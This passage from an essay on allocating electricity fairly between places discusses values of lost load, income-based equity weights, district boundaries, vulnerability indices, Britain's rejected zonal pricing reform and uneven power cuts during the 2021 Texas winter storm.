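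Dividing by electricity use can also mislead. NERA found that people mind a power cut more in winter, yet the value per megawatt-hour is lower then because they use more electricity. Suppose a household would want £12 in compensation for a winter cut that deprives it of 1 kilowatt-hour, and £10 for a summer cut that deprives it of 0.5 kilowatt-hours. The winter cut is worse for the household, but the value of lost load is £12 per kilowatt-hour in winter and £20 in summer. Similarly, an operator who used these values as welfare weights to compare places might cut power to a district of electrically heated homes first because each home there uses so much electricity.

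In Australia, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) publishes different values for different areas. It surveys households and most businesses about what they would be willing to pay, as AER's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) explains, and adjusts the results each year for inflation, most recently by 3.81 percent (AER (2025)). The household figures in AER's *2025 Residential VCR segments ($/kWh)* (2025) include these:

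| Area | A$ per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Climate zones 3 and 4, regional | 25.81 |
| Climate zone 5, city and suburbs, New South Wales | 36.72 |
| Climate zone 5, regional | 43.75 |
| Climate zone 5, city and suburbs, South Australia | 55.69 |
| Climate zone 6, regional | 40.38 |
| Climate zone 6, city and suburbs | 57.20 |

The highest figure is 2.2 times the lowest. If Near had the lowest value and Far the highest, an operator maximizing total value would send all the capacity to Far, because the ratio is above 2. The figures are mainly used to decide whether a network investment is worth its cost, and AER doesn't intend them for choosing whom to cut off. But a higher value can still justify more investment in an area, and so lead to fewer cuts there later.

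The AER's standard values apply only to outages of up to 12 hours, and the regulator is studying longer ones separately after storms in Queensland and Victoria. The harm from an outage doesn't rise in simple proportion to its length. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts from the value of lost load and adds the most significant harms that this value omits, arriving at ten kinds of cost to households. An operator who multiplied a value for short outages by 72 hours would probably underestimate the harm to the people who waited longest.

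The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to judging public spending, also warns that survey answers about willingness to pay are often biased or inconsistent, and recommends using them only when there is no robust evidence from actual behaviour. In Australia, the Justice and Equity Centre's *VCR methodology revised draft determination* (2024) argued that surveys alone were not an adequate basis for the values and asked the regulator to add well-constructed deliberation with customers. Deliberation seems reasonable for a question most people have never thought about, though a few well-informed panels couldn't supply a separate figure for every area.

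### Time, income and equity weights

On roads, the equivalent measure is the *value of travel time*, the amount people would pay to save an hour. Researchers can often estimate it from behaviour. A driver who pays a £3 toll to save 15 minutes values an hour at £12 or more. But a cleaner who takes the slow road may lose a shift by arriving late, while a lawyer who pays the toll may only gain time for coffee. The lawyer's time is still valued more highly, because a pound matters less to a richer person.

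One remedy is an *equity weight*, a welfare weight based on income. The UK government's formula is

weight = (median income of the nation / median income of the group)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for household size. A pound counts about 2.5 times for a group with half the national median income and 0.4 times for a group with double. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted results next to the weighted ones, so that a minister can see how much the weighting changed.

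The exponent reflects how fast an extra pound loses importance as income rises. The UK government took 1.3 from a review of international evidence, and its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* describes a range of plausible values. An exponent of 1 would give the group with half the median income a weight of 2, and an exponent of 1.5 would give it a weight of 2.8.

These weights would change the result in the case where Far's residents would pay 3 per unit and Near's would pay 1. If Far's median income is three times Near's, a pound counts about 4.2 times as much in Near as in Far. Far's 3 is then equivalent to about 0.7 in Near, which is less than Near's 1, so the operator goes back to delivering 40 and 10 instead of sending everything to Far.

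The other remedy is to use one standard value for everyone. The Green Book treats the value of travel time as a "generic price", a figure that officials take from agreed research rather than from a market. British network companies have done much the same with a single value of lost load (VoLL). But a single value hides differences in need, as the single penalty did in Fang and colleagues' simulation. Electricity North West's *VoLL summary factsheet* reports large differences between rural and urban customers, and for people in vulnerable circumstances, that the single figure does not reflect. A National Grid project reached a similar conclusion.

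A single value with explicit exceptions for medical need is probably safer than equity weights for decisions that operators make in minutes, because it is easy to check and doesn't require income data. When an investment takes years to plan, there is time to collect that data and argue about the weights.

### Who counts as being in a place

Before adding up losses, the operator needs to decide whose losses to count. The Green Book defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. That limit is natural for a government spending its own taxpayers' money, but Northern Ireland shares an electricity market with the Republic of Ireland. Applying the definition literally would mean counting a power cut in Newry and ignoring one a few miles away in Dundalk. Similarly, a dam operator who counted only people around the reservoir would leave out farmers like Cochrane, who live downstream.

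Values of lost load cover customers, so they can miss other people harmed by an outage, such as a commuter stuck in a dark station or a resident of the next town whose tap water depends on a pump in this one. Australia's values, set out in the AER's *Values of customer reliability* (2024), cover households, businesses and very large businesses. Traffic controllers can make a similar mistake by counting vehicles instead of people, which gives a full bus no more weight than a car with one person in it.

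Losses to firms are harder to assign to a place. If a factory in Far loses power, the loss may fall on shareholders abroad, workers who live in Near and customers all over the country. Counting all of it as Far's loss overstates what the people of Far have at stake. This need not matter to a strict utilitarian, because the total is the same wherever the loss falls. But anyone trying to help the worst-off place could end up protecting the factory's owners when they meant to help the people who live around it.

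### How boundaries change the answer

Rules that compare places also depend on where one place ends and the next begins. Suppose a town has four blocks with the same number of homes, and last year they lost power for these numbers of hours:

| | West | East | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| South | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | |

The south is worse off if the town is divided into northern and southern districts, but the west is worse off if the division is between west and east. The northwest block was without power the longest, yet the north-south division puts it in the better-off district because the blocks to its east never lost power. Under that division, an operator who helps the worst-off district would send the next repair crew south.

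The allocation also depends on the number of districts. Under the Nash rule, Near gets 30 units and Far gets 15. If the council splits Far into two equal districts, the operator maximizes a product of three numbers instead of two, so Near gets 20 and each half of Far gets 10. Far gains 5 units in total, although its residents and their needs haven't changed. Maximin is even more sensitive if it compares district totals, since Near and each half of Far would then get 12.

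The operator can prevent this by measuring supply per home and giving each district an exponent proportional to its population. The Nash rule then returns to 30 and 15, and maximin to 20 and 20, however the council divides Far. Maximizing the plain total doesn't need the correction, because the sum over all homes is the same wherever the boundaries are drawn. Critics of utilitarianism rarely acknowledge this advantage.

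Counting people doesn't solve the problem of the northwest block, though, because an average hides differences inside a district. Operators can only fix this by considering smaller areas or individual homes, which they often can't do because they lack the data or because their switches control whole feeders.

### Do vulnerability indices find the people who lose power?

Officials often use an index of social vulnerability as a proxy for losses they can't measure. The Biden administration's Justice40 initiative, which the Trump administration ended in 2025, aimed to send 40 percent of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. Those communities were identified with the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool (CEJST), which classifies census tracts, areas that typically hold a few thousand people. A tract generally qualified if it had both a high share of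 low-income residents and a serious environmental or social burden. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has another index, the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), which covers income, household type, minority status, housing and transport.

In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, Pollack, Piansky and colleagues tested both on a synthetic grid that resembles the one in Texas. They simulated five days in June 2021 when wildfire risk was high. The utility had to switch off or bury the most dangerous lines. Burying them cost $7 million a mile, so a budget of $1 billion covered about 140 miles. The model first chose lines to minimize the total power lost, then did so again under four versions of the 40 percent rule. Finally, it minimized the percentage of power lost by whichever racial or ethnic group lost the largest percentage.

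| How the model chose lines to bury | Demand unserved, everyone (%) | Demand unserved, Indigenous people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None buried | 1.22 | 2.52 |
| Smallest total loss | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Same, with 40% of spending for CEJST areas | 0.35 | 1.07 |
| Same, with 40% of the improvement for CEJST areas | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Same, with 40% of spending for SVI areas | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| Same, with 40% of the improvement for SVI areas | 0.37 | 0.88 |
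| Smallest loss for the worst-hit group | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Indigenous people lost more electricity under three of the four index rules than when vulnerability was ignored. Spending per Indigenous resident rose, but the money went to areas with few people or expensive lines, so it prevented fewer power cuts.

Pollack and colleagues blame what they call "the curse of aggregation". Even in the tracts with the highest Indigenous share, Indigenous people were less than 5 percent of the population, so a tract's average was a poor measure of their circumstances. The indices were also only weakly related to fire risk. About 38 percent of Texas tracts counted as vulnerable under the SVI, but only 28 percent of the tracts that lost power did. Pollack and colleagues tried a version of CEJST based on wildfire risk and incomes within Texas, but it worked no better.

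Their own estimates also rely on averages. They had no record of which homes lost power, so they divided each loss among groups by their share of the local population. The results can therefore show that Indigenous people live in places that lose more power, but not that they lose more than their neighbours. The figures also come from one simulated week. Still, the test gives good reason to doubt that a general-purpose index will find the people most at risk from a particular hazard.

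Protecting groups directly worked better for Indigenous people, but it raised the total loss by about half and left every other group worse off than under the plan with the smallest total loss. Combining it with the CEJST rule on improvement reduced the total loss to 0.41 percent, with a loss of 0.79 percent for Indigenous people. Using race explicitly may be illegal for public investments in some states, and it replaces the problem of where to draw boundaries on a map with the problem of which groups to compare.

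### How much evidence a comparison needs

Comparing gains and losses is most justified between people in nearly the same position. Hall and colleagues give the example of identical rooftop solar systems on the same tariff, where a cut of one kilowatt-hour costs each owner the same. To compare losses from power cuts, an operator would need evidence of what happens to people, such as how much food they throw away or how many hours they spend in a dangerously hot home. Money values from surveys don't justify adding up people's welfare unless they are first corrected for income.

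Comparing levels of welfare requires less precision but more information about each person's situation. Hours without power are a fair guide to who is worse off among similar homes, but a poor one if some have batteries and others have ventilators. An operator following maximin therefore needs household records of backup supplies and medical needs; tract averages are not enough. An operator using a rule that adjusts the average for inequality needs good evidence of both gains and levels.

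Where costs are private, as with farmers or factories, the Nash rule requires the least information. The operator still has to know how each party's own gain grows with supply, and to justify the benchmark from which gains are measured. Zero service is a natural benchmark if everyone would otherwise get nothing, but it would be misleading for a factory with its own generator.

Sen showed in 1970 that a rough comparison can be enough to rank some plans. In the two-district example, the same plan has the largest total until a unit in Far is worth twice as much as one in Near. The Green Book calls such a threshold a switching value and tells officials to calculate it. If the evidence puts the ratio of the two values between 0.5 and 1.5, more research won't change the plan. But if the ratio were 2.2, as it is between the highest and lowest Australian areas, a 10 percent error could decide which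 district gets most of the power.

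## Do the winners pay the losers? Disputes over locational electricity prices

If the winners pay the losers in full, nobody has to compare one place's loss with another's gain. Locational prices seem to make this practical, because the operator collects congestion revenue that it can pass on to the losers. Great Britain spent three years considering whether to split its electricity market into price zones and decided against it in July 2025, partly because ministers could not promise that every household would gain.

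### Wind in the north, demand in the south

Britain has a lot of wind power in Scotland and a lot of demand in southern England, and the lines between them are often full. Companies still trade wholesale electricity at one national price, as if any power station could reach any customer. The national operator, NESO, then has to *redispatch*, paying northern wind farms to produce less and southern gas plants to produce more. This cost over £2 billion in 2023, according to *Risk and Reward of Transitioning from a National to a Zonal Electricity Market* (Franken, Lyden and Friedrich, 2025). The energy department's plan, *Reformed National Pricing (RNP)* (DESNZ, 2026), reports a projection that the cost may peak at around £7 billion in 2030. Citizens Advice expects the wider cost of balancing the grid to add £60 to £140 a year to household bills at its peak, and to take a larger share of income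 from poorer households.

*Zonal pricing* gives each of a few large areas its own price. To see who gains and who loses, suppose the north uses 2 megawatt-hours an hour, the south uses 10, and the line between them can carry 4. Northern wind farms cost nothing to run, and southern gas plants charge £90 a megawatt-hour.

Suppose the wind farms could produce 10 megawatt-hours in a windy hour. They sell all 10 in the national market, and gas plants sell another 2 and set the price at £90 per megawatt-hour. But only 6 of the 10 can reach a customer, so NESO pays gas plants another £360 to produce the missing 4, while the wind farms keep the £900 from their sales. With two zones, the price is zero in the north and £90 in the south. The wind farms earn nothing, and the line between the zones, which is at capacity, brings in £360 of congestion revenue.

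In a storm the wind farms could produce 14, more than the whole country needs, so the national price falls to zero. NESO still has to buy 6 megawatt-hours of gas power for the south, at a cost of £540. The prices with two zones are the same as before. If all customers share redispatch costs equally, they pay these amounts per megawatt-hour:

| Arrangement | Windy hour: north | Windy hour: south | Storm: north | Storm: south |
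|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national price | £120 | £120 | £45 | £45 |
| Two zones, congestion revenue to wind farms | £0 | £90 | £0 | £90 |
| Two zones, congestion revenue to southern customers | £0 | £54 | £0 | £54 |
| Two zones, one average price for customers after using the revenue | £45 | £45 | £45 | £45 |

Southern customers gain from zones in the windy hour, even without a refund, because gas was already setting their price and they no longer pay for redispatch. In the storm, they lose even if they get all the congestion revenue. The effect on the south therefore depends on how often wind would set the national price.

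The gas plants burn the same amount of fuel in every case, so in this example zones only move money between people. On a real grid, zones can also save fuel. When wind pushes the national price down, batteries in the south charge and undersea cables export power to Europe, even though the south is short of power. NESO then has to run even more gas plants. A high southern price would give the owners of those batteries and cables a reason to discharge and import instead.

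### Three past years with six zones

Franken and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, estimated what would have happened if Britain had been split into six price zones from 2022 to 2024. Their model covers 437 power stations, batteries and other units in each half-hour. They used actual market prices and each day's available output, then adjusted the capacity of the lines until the model curtailed as much power as the real operator had.

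Customers' total cost over the three years fell from about £120 billion to £113 billion, a saving of £9.4 a megawatt-hour, or roughly £2.3 billion a year. About £3.1 of the £9.4 came from running the system more efficiently. The other £6.3 was congestion revenue, which went to customers in the model.

Zones made almost no difference in 69 percent of hours, when there was too little wind to fill the lines. Most of the saving came in the 30 percent of hours that resembled the windy hour above. Wind set the national price in only about 1 percent of hours, and even then the average customer saved £5 a megawatt-hour, counting the congestion revenue.

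These savings are averages for the whole country. Franken and colleagues break down the effect on producers by region, measured as income minus running costs:

| Type of plant | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and nuclear | About 30% lower | Little change, often a gain |
| Gas and other thermal plants | More than 60% lower | From no change to a gain, depending on balancing costs |
| Batteries and pumped storage | About 10% higher | About 10% higher |

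Wind farms lose in different ways depending on their subsidy. Older ones receive a fixed payment on top of the market price, so a lower local price reduces their income. Newer ones have a *contract for difference*, which tops up the market price to an agreed strike price. This protects them against low prices but pays nothing for power they can't sell, and they would sell less in a zone with too much wind.

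Franken and colleagues tested three ways of protecting the northern plants. The first keeps the agreed strike prices and calculates the top-up from the local price. The results above already include this protection, so the average loss remains about 30 percent. The second also uses congestion revenue to bring older plants up to the national average price for each unit they sell. About half the generators recover their old income, but many remain around 20 percent short because they sell less. The third pays each plant according to what it would have sold in the national market and spreads the shortfall evenly, so each recovers about 97 percent of its old income.

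The second and third schemes use up all the congestion revenue, and customers keep £3.1 a megawatt-hour, or about £750 million a year. The reform therefore passes the compensation test, and renewable generators, at least, are almost fully compensated. But if the £6.3 goes to wind farms, it can't also protect southern households, and an average saving of £3.1 doesn't show that those households would gain. The risk to them was small in 2022–2024, when wind rarely set the national price. It could become much larger if the national price is zero about half the time by 2030, a projection that Franken and colleagues cite.

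How much compensation the wind farms deserve is also open to dispute. Their owners invested on the understanding that there would be one national price, and a government that wants more wind farms has good reason not to surprise the people who build them. But part of what the owners would lose is payment for electricity that could never have reached anyone. That seems to me their weakest claim to compensation, or at least the one southern households have most reason to resist.

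The £9.4 figure is probably too high as a forecast. Gas prices were exceptional in 2022, and many wind farms then had subsidies that let them sell at negative prices, which widened the gap between north and south. The compensation schemes are also simplified. If a wind farm receives a top-up only on what it sells, it has a reason to keep lowering its bid to secure a sale. Franken and colleagues leave out this effect and say that the schemes would be hard to introduce without distorting bids.

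### Why the forecasts disagree

Octopus Energy, a supplier that campaigned for zones, paid for the most favourable recent forecast, FTI Consulting's *Updated Assessment of the Impact of Locational Pricing in Great Britain* (2026). It estimates that customers would gain £54.8 billion in today's terms from 2030 to 2050. They would save £51.4 billion on redispatch and receive £66.5 billion in congestion revenue, but would pay £52.4 billion more for wholesale power and £10.8 billion more in top-ups to generators. Without the congestion revenue, they would be about £12 billion worse off.

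Producers would lose £41.4 billion and get £10.8 billion of it back through the top-ups. Customers could cover the remaining £30.6 billion and still be £24.2 billion ahead, which is FTI's estimate of the net benefit to the country. FTI estimates the customer saving at an average of about £40 a year per household. The largest benefits, £33.7 billion, would arise in one zone across northern England and Wales.

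FTI also lists a benefit of £20 to £40 per household from building power stations in better places. That figure shouldn't count in favour of zones, because it is the government's estimate for its own planning policy, which FTI did not model.

SSE, an energy company with large wind farms in Scotland, paid for LCP Delta's *Impacts of Beyond 2030 network plans on zonal pricing* (2024). LCP Delta estimated a benefit of £11 billion but found that a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the cost of capital would cancel it. A rise of a full point would produce a net cost of £8 billion to £19 billion. The cost of capital is the return that investors require. It matters a great deal for wind farms because they incur most of their costs before they sell any power. Customers eventually pay for a higher return through higher strike prices.

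FTI Consulting estimates that SSE would keep £2.5 billion more under the national price than under *nodal pricing*, a finer version of zones in which each connection point has its own price. Octopus has an interest on the other side. These interests are good reasons to check the models' assumptions, though they don't make a model wrong.

Consultants at AFRY (2025) explain that a zonal market saves more when the network is more congested. Their central estimate of the savings was £3.3 billion for 2030–2050, according to Franken and colleagues, and a rise of 0.31 percentage points in the cost of capital would cancel it. In AFRY's model, each 0.01-point rise costs about £100 million. At that rate, it would take a rise of roughly 2.4 points to cancel FTI's estimate of £24.2 billion. The disagreement is therefore only partly about whether investors would charge more for capital, since FTI's estimate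 of the savings before any such increase is about seven times AFRY's.

Much of that depends on how many new lines Britain builds and how soon. In LCP Delta's study, upgrading one congested boundary reduced the break-even rise from 0.6 to 0.4 points. FTI argues that zones might in turn make £22 billion of planned lines not worth building. Batteries and undersea cables matter too, because zones can improve less in a model where the national market already uses them well.

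Franken and colleagues estimate a likely benefit of £1 billion to £2 billion a year from 2030, which is closer to FTI's estimate. They scaled up their results for past years to match a forecast of five times as much curtailment. The benefit will be smaller if the government builds lines faster than that forecast assumes, but I doubt that will happen, because large transmission projects often run late.

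There is much less evidence about the cost of capital itself. Investors say that zones would make their income harder to predict, especially after a contract for difference ends, usually halfway through a wind farm's life. Supporters reply that many of the same companies already invest in countries with locational prices. Franken and colleagues found little empirical evidence that such markets are riskier, but that doesn't show they are safe.

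### What the government chose instead

DESNZ's *Review of electricity market arrangements (REMA)* (2025) gives four reasons for keeping one national price instead of zonal prices. A wind farm's sales in a zone would be hard to forecast, and the boundaries might move during its lifetime, so zonal prices would be a poor guide to where to build. Investors would want a higher return. The change would take seven years. Consumers in different regions would also pay different prices, with no "simple way to guarantee that all consumers would be made better off".

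That guarantee is much stricter than the compensation test, and it favours whatever arrangement is already in place. If Britain had started with zones, a minister could have refused to abolish them on the same grounds, since a single price would raise bills in parts of Scotland. An earlier energy secretary, Claire Coutinho, said in 2024 that every household would benefit from reform, "whether they are in Glasgow, Grimsby or Guildford". As the windy hour shows, that could be true, though an event like the storm could make it false.

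Outsiders have struggled to check which regions ministers expected to lose. In its December 2024 *REMA autumn update*, DESNZ promised to publish a cost-benefit analysis alongside the final decision. It announced the decision without one and promised the analysis for later in 2025. The analysis had still not appeared by March 2026, according to Octopus Energy's evidence to a parliamentary committee.

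The seven-year estimate is easier to test. FTI thinks two to three years would be enough, and Octopus points out that Sweden took 15 months. But FTI's own comparison shows that Ontario spent six years on testing and implementation alone, partly because of the pandemic. So seven years looks pessimistic but not absurd.

The replacement, *reformed national pricing*, relies on planning. A national map will show where new power stations and storage should go, and network charges will encourage companies to build there. Customers will not pay those charges according to where they live. This could reduce future congestion, but an annual charge gives a battery owner in Kent no reason to stop charging on a night when the south is short of power. The government is working on changes to short-term balancing to address this.

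Progress has been slow. The delivery plan promised for 2025 came out on 21 April 2026 and asked for views on several options. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) still expected decisions on them later in the year. The national map was due by the end of 2026, but Octopus says it will not be ready until 2027 at the earliest, and the new network charges may not arrive until 2029.

Britain's government has also changed since the decision. Alencar (2026), in *Burnham's battle to lower energy costs amid net zero pressure*, reports that the new chancellor, John Healey, has made cheaper energy the first priority. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has called on ministers to reopen the debate on zonal pricing (BusinessGreen, *Tony Blair Institute calls for re-opening of zonal pricing debate*, 2026). But DESNZ's *The UK's clean electrification roadmap* (2026), published on 12 November, emphasises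 building lines and connecting projects faster.

The replacement policy explicitly protects existing generators. DESNZ says it does not intend to change signed contracts, and it is working on transitional arrangements for wind farms and other plants facing new network charges. Customers get a single price, with more and more exceptions. Octopus cites £1 billion of discounts for households near new grid infrastructure, and says typical electricity bills already vary by about 15 percent between regions. Data centres in the government's AI Growth Zones are due to get £24 a megawatt-hour off in Scotland, compared with £14 in north-east England. Ministers rejected local prices as unfair but are now reintroducing some of them one at a time, mostly at other customers' expense.

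### Local prices for generators, average prices for households

A government can use local prices to run the grid without charging them to households. Italy did this for years, paying generators the price in their own zone and charging customers a national average. Since Ontario introduced nodal pricing on 1 May 2025, generators have earned the price at their own connection point, while most customers who buy at wholesale prices pay a province-wide average. Most households pay regulated rates, which are the same across the province for the electricity itself, though delivery charges vary by local utility.

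In the example with the windy hour and the storm, an average price of £45 leaves no customer worse off than under the national price in either hour. Southern customers receive their compensation through the price, so they don't have to trust a later government to pay it. Northern customers give up the chance of free power. The wind farms still lose £900 in the windy hour, which is exactly what customers save, because zones save no fuel in this example. To compensate the wind farms in full and still leave customers better off, the reform has to make real savings from batteries and cables.

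Averaging largely answers the British government's worry about regional prices. DESNZ replied to proposals of this general kind that smoothing out the differences would create new fairness problems and make the system more complicated. This objection has some merit. A household in Scotland that pays the average has no special reason to charge its car on a windy night. If the government let northern customers choose their local price instead, they would switch as soon as it saved them money, and the price for everyone else would rise from £45 to £54.

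Averaging prices raises bills for people who are cheap to serve. In the two-district example, a uniform price raised Near's bill and cut Far's. US utilities have similarly charged the same rates throughout their service areas for nearly a century, even in states where the wholesale market has local prices. The law professor Troy Rule argues that this overcharges city customers to subsidize places that cost more to serve because of terrain, sparse population or wildfire risk (Legal Theory Blog's *Rule on Electricity Zoning* (2026)). He wants rates to vary more by location.

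That criticism is strongest where people knowingly chose an expensive location. It is weaker in southern England, where households had no say in whether the country built its wind farms in Scotland before the lines to carry the power.

### How large should a price zone be?

Germany has much the same geography as Britain, with wind in the north, heavy industry in the south and too few power lines between them. In 2025 a review by Europe's transmission operators recommended splitting the German price zone, but the parties forming Germany's new government had already agreed that April to keep it whole, and Germany refused.

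Franken and colleagues report that the review estimated the gain at €250 million to €340 million a year for Germany and Luxembourg, which share a zone. That is at most about €4 per person. A southern household that uses 3 megawatt-hours a year would lose €15 if its price rose by €5 a megawatt-hour, so for many people the change in their local price would matter far more than the overall gain. Octopus Energy says that the EU energy regulators' agency, ACER, found the review had underestimated the benefits by up to 80 percent. Even a much larger gain would leave open the question of who would compensate southern customers.

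Congestion revenue could in principle compensate the losers. But EU law gives priority to spending it on maintaining and expanding capacity between zones, and lets regulators use it to lower network charges only once those needs are met. Southern Germans would therefore have had no guarantee of compensation, which is a good reason for them to object to the split even if it would have made the country as a whole better off.

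A large zone also has winners and losers, but they are harder to see. When wind lowers Britain's national price, cables in the south are scheduled to export power to France that the lines from Scotland can't deliver. FTI Consulting estimates that these "phantom exports" will cost British customers £18.7 billion between 2030 and 2050 and save French customers £40.4 billion through lower prices. French generators would lose income from those lower prices, so France as a whole would gain less than its customers save. British customers never agreed to this arrangement, and few know it exists.

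Price zones don't have to follow national borders either. Austria shared a zone with Germany until 2018, and Luxembourg still does, while Norway has five zones and Sweden has four. Smaller zones allow more efficient use of the grid, although most of the benefit comes from the first splits. FTI estimates that zones in Britain would bring nearly four fifths of the net benefit of setting a separate price at every connection point.

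A government can use one set of boundaries to run the grid and another to share its costs. Ontario calculates prices at individual connection points but shares costs across the province. In Britain, engineers could draw the zones around the congested lines, while Parliament decided separately whether households in Kent and Aberdeen should pay the same. The government would still have to negotiate the wind farms' compensation, but southern households could protect their bills without opposing a better-run grid.

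## Do the same places lose each time? Power cuts and water

If zonal pricing had raised bills in southern England, the government could have compensated households through the price of electricity. But a household that loses power for three days, or whose kitchen floods a metre deep, often gets nothing unless it sues. So it matters a lot whether the same households lose every time.

In the two-district example, maximizing the total gives Near 40 units and Far 10. If Far is the expensive district to serve in each of ten shortages, Near gets everything it wants every time and Far ends up 300 units short. If each district is the expensive one in five of the ten, both average 25 units per shortage, which is more than the 20 they would get from equal shares every time. Residents of both districts then have good reason to accept the rule, but Far's residents have very little reason to accept it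 if their district is always the expensive one. The same district often loses repeatedly, because hospitals, power lines and water mains stay where they are for decades.

### How sparing a hospital exposes the next neighbourhood

Utilities try to keep hospitals, fire stations and waterworks running during a shortage, so neighbours on the same feeder keep their power too. In *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021), the energy consultant Alison Silverstein describes these neighbours as "essentially freeloading". She adds that feeders without critical customers tend to serve more people on low incomes.

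A list of exemptions that works well in a mild shortage can stop rotation altogether in a severe one. Suppose a city has 100 feeders with equal loads. Thirty-five serve a critical customer, and the utility holds another 25 in reserve for the automatic frequency relays, which leaves 40 to share any planned cuts. If the operator has to switch off 10 at a time, each of the 40 loses power for a quarter of the time. If it has to switch off 28, each loses power 70 percent of the time. If it has to switch off 40, all of them stay off until the shortage ends.

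In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations in Texas and reduced the supply of gas. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered cuts that lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 megawatts, about 28 percent of its record winter demand. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by staff of the US energy regulator, found that the size and length of the cuts made rotation difficult. Utilities had reserved circuits with 25 percent of peak demand for the automatic relays, but had to cut power to some of them anyway. According to Skibell and Lee, many utilities left some neighbourhoods without power until the crisis was over.

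Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC's staff surveyed were also missing from the list of critical customers, so utilities cut power to some of the sites that supplied fuel to power stations. This made the gas shortage worse, although most of the affected power stations already had fuel problems before the cuts began.

### Who lost power in Texas

Utilities published very little about which neighbourhoods they had cut off, so researchers used other evidence. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) used satellite images of the state at night, and counted a spot about 450 metres across as blacked out if it was much darker than usual. *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) surveyed households by phone five months after the storm. *Energy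 Inequality in Climate Hazards* (Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues, 2022) inferred outages around Houston from falls in mobile phone activity. Skibell and Lee obtained figures from Austin's city-owned utility for the morning of 16 February.

| Study | What it compared | Race and ethnicity | Income | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah et al. | Census block groups, typically under 2,000 people, across Texas | 33% of people lost power in areas with a high minority share, 18–19% in mostly white areas | Odds of an outage rose with income | County, snow, critical facilities, membership of the ERCOT grid |
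| Grineski and colleagues | 753 households in eight metropolitan areas | 58.6 hours without power for Black households, 34.8 for white; no clear difference for Hispanic households | No clear difference | Household type, home ownership, severity of the freeze, grid |
| Coleman and colleagues | Census tracts in Harris County, which includes most of Houston | No significant difference | No difference overall; among the hardest-hit tracts, the poorest quarter waited about 3 days longer | None |
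| Skibell and Lee | ZIP codes in Austin | 62–77% of customers lost power in two historically Black and Latino ZIP codes, 8% downtown | No significant correlation across the city | None |

Shah et al. and Grineski and colleagues give the best evidence of a racial gap, because they used different methods and both controlled for income. Their results don't match exactly, since Grineski and colleagues found the gap only for Black households, whereas Shah et al. put all minorities in one group. Grineski and colleagues' survey included just 81 Black households, and respondents may have misremembered how long their outages lasted. Shah et al.'s satellite estimates agreed well with Austin's own figures, but in Houston they missed about a quarter of the places where sensors had recorded an outage.

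Much of the statewide gap comes from which counties lost power. When Shah et al. compared areas within the same county, the odds of an outage rose by about 1 percent for each extra percentage point of minority residents. At that rate, the odds are about 1.8 times as high in an area with 80 percent minority residents as in one with 20 percent.

The disagreement over income is harder to resolve. In what Shah et al. call their most complex model, wealthy areas with many minority residents were the most likely to go dark, at 70 to 80 percent, compared with 30 to 35 percent for wealthy white areas. Coleman and colleagues found the longest outages in poor tracts. These findings could both be right, because an area can be less likely to lose power but wait longer to get it back. Another possibility is that richer households could more easily leave for a hotel. An empty house looks dark from space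 even after the power returns, and its owners' phones are elsewhere.

In 2021 UMass Amherst announced an early version of the satellite analysis, which found that areas with many minority residents were four times as likely to lose power. *Energy justice beyond the wire* (Sovacool, Carley and Kiesling, 2024) repeats that figure, but the 2023 paper gives a lower range of 1.5 to 3 times, which is better to use.

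### The operator's choice or the layout of the circuits?

None of this evidence shows that anyone chose neighbourhoods by race. Austin Energy blamed the grid's layout, saying some areas lost more power because they had no critical customers. Shah et al. tested this explanation and found that a critical facility reduced an area's odds of an outage by only 16 percent, which left most of the racial gap unexplained.

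That test probably understates the effect. A feeder can run through several block groups, so a hospital in one also protects people on the same feeder in the others. But in some Austin ZIP codes with hospitals, more than half of customers still lost power, so critical facilities can't fully explain which places lost power. Ice may also have damaged old or badly maintained lines in some neighbourhoods more than others.

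The utilities' own records could settle much of this. An investigator would need to know which customers each feeder served, whether the utility had exempted it, and when staff switched it off and on. The chief executive of Oncor, which runs the wires around Dallas, told state lawmakers that the cuts had affected the city's historically Black south side and historically white north side roughly equally. Oncor had no breakdown by ZIP code to check his claim.

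Even complete records would only show who lost power and which rule the utility had followed. To find out whether it could have used a fairer rule, an engineer would have to simulate the night with the same switches and broken power stations but a different list of feeders. Operators who had to cut 10,000 megawatts within about three hours probably had few good alternatives, but their companies had much more freedom in the years before the storm.

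Silverstein and Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas, recommend dividing the grid into smaller circuits. In the example with 100 feeders, suppose the utility adds switches that split each of the 35 critical feeders into ten sections. It then needs to exempt only the section with the hospital on each, or 3.5 feeders' worth of load, and the other 31.5 can join the rotation. When the operator has to switch off 28 feeders' worth, each customer in the rotation loses power 39 percent of the time instead of 70. Smart meters could in theory switch off individual homes, but Rhodes said that the Texas system could handle only a couple of thousand such requests a day. FERC's final report also recommended improving the ability to rotate cuts.

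In 1928 Austin's council adopted a plan that created a "Negro District" east of downtown, and local officials trace the area's lack of critical facilities to segregation. An operator who follows a neutral list today can therefore pass on the effects of segregation. That gives the city a strong reason to pay for better switches there first, whatever caused most of the gap in 2021.

### Who waits longest after a storm

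Coleman and colleagues describe the standard order in which repair crews restore power. Crews first make dangerous lines safe and start on damaged equipment, then reconnect critical facilities, then make the repairs that restore the most customers in the least time. They reach small groups of customers last.

This order has a good case behind it, because it reduces the total time homes spend without power. Suppose one crew has two four-hour repairs to make, one that will reconnect 500 homes and another that will reconnect 20 at the end of a country road. If the crew starts with the larger group, the homes spend a total of 2,160 hours without power. In the reverse order, the total is 4,080. But the same 20 homes will be last again after later storms.

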